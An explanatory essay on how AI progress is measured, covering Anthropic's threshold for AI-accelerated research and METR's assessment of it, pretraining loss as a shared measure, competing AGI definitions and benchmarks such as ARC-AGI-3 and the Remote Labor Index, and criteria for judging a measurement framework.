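A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in July 2026, with a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

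Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident and considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR read that version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

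METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its own investigation on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, and compares progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

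| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Main AECI calculation | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR thinks the figure in the last row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

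These estimates make it likely that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they can't show whether it sped up by more or less than a factor of 2. A policy with a threshold at exactly 2 needs a rule for this situation, such as treating the threshold as crossed once the central estimate comes close. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

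The public also can't check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The second condition, about the cause, is harder to assess. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation, believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though she writes that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

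The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing page of comments. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough then.

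METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress was still fast a year later, and most of the evidence on that isn't public.

A one-off jump could also look like a faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Anthropic's larger Mythos model, with no change in speed afterwards. He thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits well.

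By dprkay's reading, METR's recent trend line rises by about 29 points a year, about twice the earlier rate of about 15. If 5 of the 29 points came from a single jump, the remaining 24 would be only 1.6 times the earlier rate.

### What "twice as fast" means

Even with perfect data, a claim that progress was twice as fast would depend on the scale. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points in one year and 29, about twice as many, in the next. On a scale where capability doubles with every 10 of those points, the second year's gain is ten times the first. A scale that compresses high scores could make the two gains equal, and all three scales would rank the models in the same order.

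Measuring progress in training compute gives a more definite answer. Ho and colleagues estimated what extra computing buys from twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families that each kept to one training recipe. On average, ten times the computing added about 0.39 units of capability. At that rate, the usual gain of 0.55 units a year was worth about 26 times as much computing:

$$e^{0.55/0.168} \approx 26, \qquad e^{1.10/0.168} \approx 700$$

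Doubling the rate of progress therefore squares the yearly factor, from 26 to about 700. This is a meaningful sense of "twice as fast", but the figures are rough. Calculating the factor of 26 from each Llama family separately gives values from 16 to nearly 100.

Cotra considers how much more work researchers would have to do to double the pace of AI progress, which comes from more computing and better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and computing keeps growing as it did, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement through more work alone takes nine times as much work.

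Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, Cotra estimates that researchers' work must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 now that the easier discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. The same acceleration can therefore be a factor of 2 if someone measures the models, as Anthropic's policy does, or 10 if they measure the researchers' work.

Two developers' speeds can be compared without assuming equal intervals by timing both over the same range of the scale. If one developer took 20 months to get from the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to that of GPT-5, and another took 10, the second was twice as fast over that range on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. METR couldn't compare Anthropic's past and present speeds this way, because Anthropic's new models span a range that its older ones never reached.

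Faster research also won't necessarily keep accelerating. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling refutes the strongest claims that limited computing power would hold back research, since AI labour grew much faster than computing power did. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

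### Pretraining loss

All of these estimates depend on a choice of benchmarks. Pretraining loss avoids that choice. Before developers teach a language model to answer questions, they train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the loss measures its error on text it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

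Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the loss as a shared measure for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees training a good predictor as the source of the intelligence that other AI techniques put to use. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts them into a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual:

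| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The unit is exact, but on its own it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Nobody could have guessed from the formula that the gap between 40% and 47% would separate GPT-4 from a model that makes mathematical discoveries. OpenAI had to observe what models at each level could do, and its forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from those observations to models that don't exist yet.

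Two models can also have the same loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference is larger than the one between the index's two reference models, and much of it came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Loss has a floor, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Nobody knows how low the floor is. On OpenAI's test text, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 covered 47% of the possible improvement if the floor is 0.5, and 79% if it is 0.7. The floor also has no known connection with human-level ability.

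*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that pretraining is still delivering gains.

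The factor of seven is partly due to the slow years before it. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, which is more than three years' progress at the slower rate, so the next few years must have added little. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the sudden drop is catching up and needn't continue at the same speed.

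The unknown floor also makes the size of the acceleration hard to judge. Under the usual scaling laws, each equal cut in loss requires multiplying the computing by a larger factor as a model nears the floor. The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is 1.9 times the earlier drop from 0.99 to 0.91. Measured by the logarithm of the computing needed under a fixed training method, the later drop is 2.6 times as large if the floor is 0.5, and 3.9 times as large if the floor is 0.7.

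Epoch AI's index shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain the mismatch. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model may write thousands before it answers, so better prediction may not make the answers equally better.

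*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki and considers Pachocki's proposal to use such measurements as safety limits. Companies would promise not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds loss excellent for research, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. A weakness of using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's post, a cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better training methods.

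A common limit would also require measuring every model's loss on the same text. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and another company's model could have a higher or lower loss on different text without being any better or worse.

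## Measures that name an endpoint

Unlike Epoch AI's index, METR's chart and OpenAI's loss curve, some measures name the point at which AI would match people. Researchers describe that goal, test AI systems against it and report how much is missing. But they describe different goals, and their results for the same system can differ greatly.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult's cognitive versatility and skill. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones, and nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now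 draw on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues settled on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so that 100 points means AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
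| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each row's score is the sum of scores on smaller tests. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which means guessing an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

The most important results are the scores of zero for storing memories. A typical question tests whether the model can recall a user's grocery list some time after the user mentioned it. Developers work around this weakness by letting models take very long inputs or by giving them a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory.

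GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Matching a well-educated adult doesn't require such a proof, so Astra couldn't score more than GPT-5's 10 points for it. This cap is appropriate for measuring how far AI is from the endpoint, but it makes the score a poor record of how much AI has improved.

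The endpoint is also higher than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, not someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below that.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

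$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

An AI could score 90% and have no long-term memory, so it could be judged either close to the endpoint or nowhere near it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

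The geometric mean takes the missing ability seriously, but it gives a strange account of what happens when the system starts to acquire it:

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 |
| 10% | 91 | 79 |
| 50% | 95 | 93 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

Each ability in this scoring scheme is worth ten points. Earning one point for memory would raise the system's overall score from 0 to 79, and earning the other nine would add only 21 more.

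Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. The two means belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati calculates $M_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the average. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He works from a slightly different set of scores, on which GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%.)

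Zeros are a problem here too, because negative powers of zero don't exist. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. On the scores in the table above, replacing the zero for memory with 1% gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 15%, even though no test could tell those two levels of memory apart.

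Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where different versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since the two percentages have no common unit. The later GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the same puzzles, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. A system with nine perfect scores and no memory could get only about 38% on Fourati's measure, so if GPT-5.5 still couldn't store memories, its two results were no longer close.

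The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. Without the speed tests, it would rise to 60%.

These choices greatly affect forecasts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about two and a half years apart. If each measure kept changing at the same pace, the arithmetic mean would reach 100% about three and a half years after GPT-5, and Fourati's score would reach it after about eleven years. The geometric mean was zero for both models, so it would never reach 100%.

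The obvious check would be to score the models of 2026, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who adds a newer model will have to decide what counts as memory. OpenAI reports that Astra, when run in the company's coding software, can keep notes across long sessions and search the earlier ones. Perhaps that is a contortion, but people also write things down, and they aren't usually considered less intelligent for it.

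### A profile of percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also lists ten abilities, but a different set, and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Speed isn't on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

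The framework has three steps:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an outside party should audit them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
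3. For each ability, report the percentage of those people whom the AI outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts, including Hendrycks's, lacked robust comparisons with people, which the second step is meant to provide. So far the framework defines an endpoint but doesn't measure how far any real system is from it, and the profiles in the paper are of three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce profiles of real systems, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they were working with academics on new tests.

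Google DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* from 2023, also uses percentiles. It rates systems on performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to perform at that level across a wide range of tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls the phrase "wide range of tasks" vague, and the list of ten abilities makes it more definite.

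However, the comparison group has changed. Most adults with a high-school education can't translate Latin, so a system that translates it badly would be far above the median of the 2026 sample but near the bottom among people who know Latin.

Percentiles have an advantage over most scores because they need only an ordinal scale. A tester can find that a system is better at reasoning than 70% of people without knowing how to measure reasoning in equal steps.

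But the percentiles aren't equal steps either. If people's scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, because many people score near the middle. Going from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1 standard deviations, over four times as much. A system that improved steadily would seem to improve quickly through the middle percentiles and then slow down near the top.

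Percentiles cannot measure improvement above the human range. The best chess programs of 2010 and 2026 both beat every person alive, so both would be at the top, and sixteen years of improvement would not show. Percentiles are also imprecise near the top. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them, and probably none is a leading mathematician. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything.

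Most people wouldn't meet their middle standard, which is to be above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one ability tend to be good at others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet the standard. A system could therefore miss this endpoint, as most of the people it is compared with do.

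### Tasks that are easy for people

Chollet's tests use a third kind of endpoint. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It doesn't list those skills. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the tests measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI. Designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't, and once AI learns to do those, they look for others.

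ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how things move and then plan how to win. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of them.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
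|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The second row shows that a nearly closed gap can mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost everything in the first two tests and almost nothing in the third. It also did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, but got about a quarter of Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have predicted either result from the earlier gaps.

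Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the sceptical view, using "harness" to mean the software around the model. The results partly support this view. In the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its reasoning preserved, it never scored below 96.7%, even on the lowest setting, which suggests that losing its earlier reasoning was the main obstacle.

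Still, the harness contained no solutions to the games, and human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. ARC Prize publishes both scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and Astra was 37 points short of that standard.

The efficiency results are more surprising. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the median excludes people who gave up or failed. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could win the games, and it reports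 that it was wrong.

Efficiency here means the number of moves. People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,000 attempts by human testers, including bonuses.

So the result showed that a general-purpose model can learn unfamiliar games of this sort in fewer moves than most successful human players. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the test covers one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is supposed to be general. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the result impressive but expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

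One task that nearly everyone can do and no AI can is enough to show that AI hasn't reached ARC Prize's endpoint. Reading an analog clock was still such a task in spring 2026. But even if AI solved every such task that designers have thought of, there could be others.

ARC Prize is considering using its next tests to measure open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Most people can't do either very well. If ARC Prize adopts these tests, the series will no longer measure which tasks are easy for people but still hard for AI, and a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

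### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. As Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him, he would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". For the list of jobs, he had in mind the job classifications of America's Job Bank. Wozniak's coffee test is close to a special case of the employment test.

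MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson then loosened the requirement, so that machines need only have the potential to automate the jobs completely, whether or not anyone lets them. That is sensible, since a law that requires a human judge is not evidence of what AI can do.

Nilsson's fraction gives no credit for part of a job, which makes it much stricter than a score on separate tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks and a system can do any given task with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it can do the whole job is

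$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If a job consists of 20 independent tasks and a system has a 90% chance of being able to do each one, it has a 12% chance of being able to do them all. A system can therefore do most of the work in an economy but be able to do very few jobs in full.

The list of jobs also changes. In an economy with 100 occupations, 40 of which machines can do, the fraction is 40%. If those 40 disappear because machines have taken them over, and 20 new ones arise that machines can't do, the fraction falls to zero. Keeping the old list avoids this, but over time more of the jobs on it will be ones that nobody has. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related point, that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it. Comparing AI with people may then be a poor way to judge how useful it is.

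Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a current test in Nilsson's spirit, made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. An AI agent has to complete each project from start to finish, to the standard a client would expect of a professional. When the test came out, the best system managed 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. That update also used better software around the models, so better models don't account for the whole gain.

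Freelance projects are probably easier to hand to an AI than ordinary jobs, because they come with a written brief and an end date and involve no physical work. But many require design or animation, which an office worker may never do. Neither the index nor Nilsson's fraction can therefore be converted into the other.

OpenAI's charter sets its own employment test by defining AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words in that title. But EconoTimes points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. OpenAI did report a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, which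 is a large gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1% but still short of the charter's "most". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, who also announced that AGI had arrived, named a definition or a test.

### A problem without a checklist

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks all such measurements are misconceived. He starts from Herbert Simon's 1973 distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem has a known starting state, a set of permitted moves and a definite way to check whether you have solved it. Chess is the standard example. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Climate change is an example, because nobody can list the possible moves against it or say for certain when it is solved.

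Roitblat argues that general intelligence is itself an ill-structured problem. A general intelligence has to come up with its own moves, so nobody can list them in advance and work out how much closer each one brings us to the goal. He sees no justification for published estimates of how near AGI is, such as one that put the necessary capabilities at 88% complete.

He illustrates this with a puzzle: if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? Someone could try thousands of arrangements without getting any nearer to an answer, then suddenly realise that it is no, because each domino covers one black and one red square and the two missing corners are the same colour. If the last obstacle to AGI is like that, we won't be able to predict from a chart of steady progress when it will be overcome.

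His second argument is that a system might pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test, and the score doesn't show which. Like Chollet on chess, he thinks tests made for people are especially unreliable for machines. His example is vocabulary, which a child has to learn but a model's designers determine.

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues contains an answer to the second argument, although it isn't a reply to Roitblat. Their definition is a set of task descriptions with examples, and passing the examples isn't enough to meet it. Graders can use whatever tests are best at the time and reword the questions to catch a system that has memorised the answers. The private tasks of Burnell and colleagues serve the same purpose.

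Roitblat is right that passing a test doesn't prove the method was general, but it can still be evidence. Suppose a general method passes a new kind of task 90% of the time and a narrow trick passes 20% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds in favor of the general method over the trick by 4.5, and three successes multiply them by about 91. This calculation only holds if the tasks are really different. If one trick works on all three, the second and third successes add no evidence.

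The first argument confuses how far a system's abilities fall short of a person's with how much research it will take to close the gap. A doctor can measure how ill a patient is, even though finding a cure may be an ill-structured problem. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the shortfall in abilities, and the domino puzzle does not rule that out.

Roitblat rightly points out that GPT-5's score of 57% on the second measure doesn't mean researchers had done 57% of the work. Its score for storing memories could rise from zero after one good idea, or stay at zero for decades.

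His predictions about AI itself have fared worse. He wrote that existing models could only report insights that people had already published, and would fail at problems whose answers nobody knew. AI has since proved many new theorems. ARC-AGI-3 also removes some of the structure that he says people always supply, because the player has to discover the goal. But each game still has a goal, and a program can check whether the player has reached it.

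### One system, several distances

GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 have scores on several of these tests, though not always with the same settings:

| Endpoint | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | 57% | |
| The same, with Fourati's average | 24% | |
| All ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | | 98.5% |
| All ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 10% to 18% | 89.2% |
| All tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use | | 48.7% |
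| All tasks in AutomationBench | | 17.4% |
| All projects in the Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 15.8% |

GPT-5's last figure comes from Hills, in *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*, and represents 4 of 240 projects. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway to one endpoint but had made very little progress toward another. Claude Fable 5 is 1.5 points from one endpoint and 84 points from another.

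These percentages measure different things in different units, so they could all be exactly right even though they differ widely. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that freelance work is 56 times as far away as the puzzles.

The spread is even wider when definitions are in words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that we got AGI when machines began to have language. He counts language models as AGI because they can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, so by his definition the distance remaining has been zero for years. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the standard at AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and says we are "almost" there. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less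 text than a person reads. Today's models are trained on vastly more, so by his standard they may not even be heading in the right direction.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the endpoint now that AI has reached it. Its main example is Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. After Huang's announcement, Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed with him that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten require something closer to superintelligence. That may be true, but Marcus did not move either of his two endpoints. He and Brundage published the tasks in 2024, well before Astra, and said in advance how many would be enough.

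## Criteria for judging a measurement framework

Choosing the tasks in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, keeps people from shaping a test to fit the result, but doesn't make it a good test. Eight questions cover most of what can go wrong with a measure of AI progress. Each can be answered yes or no, though the answer may depend on the claim someone wants to make.

### Does it measure what it names?

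No single experiment can establish that a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A test of "reasoning", for example, should cover the main kinds of reasoning, including those that are hard to grade. Models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests. Its scores shouldn't depend much on anything other than reasoning ability, such as whether a model puts its answer in the right format.

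Many benchmarks fall short of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but did not clearly define them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models.

A measurement framework should include statistics that show whether a ranking may be due to chance. If one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 74, the standard error of the gap is about 6.3 percentage points. The 4-point lead is smaller than the standard error, so it is weak evidence that the second model reasons better, even if the questions are perfect.

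Epoch AI has begun to grade other people's benchmarks. Of the eight in its October 2026 batch, it rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and it lacked enough information to judge the other four (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight is a small number, but anyone choosing a benchmark should expect that sometimes they won't be able to find out whether it is any good.

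The easiest fix is often to give the measure a more modest name. A set of school mathematics problems that may never meet this criterion under the name "intelligence" meets it easily under the name "school mathematics problems".

### Does its scale support the claims people make from it?

Ordinal scores support claims about who is ahead, but not about how far ahead they are or how fast they are progressing. For example, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of AI on Epoch AI's own office work and reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet.

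Meeting 65% of a task's requirements doesn't necessarily mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If any competent draft would meet 13 of a task's 20 requirements, a model can score 65% without having started on the difficult part. In Epoch's trial, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

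These results support the claim that these two models met more of the requirements than the others, but they don't support the claim that AI can do two-thirds of the job.

### Does it have room at the top?

A measure has room at the top if a system clearly better than today's best would get a clearly higher score. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, had plenty of room in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

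OpenAI lists five models' scores on the revised version: 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. The percentages fit a set of about 41 problems. If that is the size of the set, Astra missed one problem, and a model much better at research mathematics could beat it by only that one.

Yet Akhtar and colleagues' saturation formula gives these five scores an index of only about 0.18, because the gap between first and fifth place is still large. The test can still separate Astra from older models, but it can't measure anything better than Astra. Anyone who relies on the gap between the leaders to detect saturation will therefore detect it late.

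Tests are also less informative when scores are near zero. A 5% score on a set as small as Tier 4 depends on two or three problems, so when Tier 4 was new it could hardly distinguish a good model from a lucky one. Such a benchmark is most informative in the months when scores are neither near zero nor near the maximum.

### Does it hold up once developers aim at it?

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, thinking of the money supply, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them to steer policy. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

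For a benchmark, the mechanism is simple. A score $M$ combines general ability $A$ with skill that helps only on this test, $S$:

$$M = A + S$$

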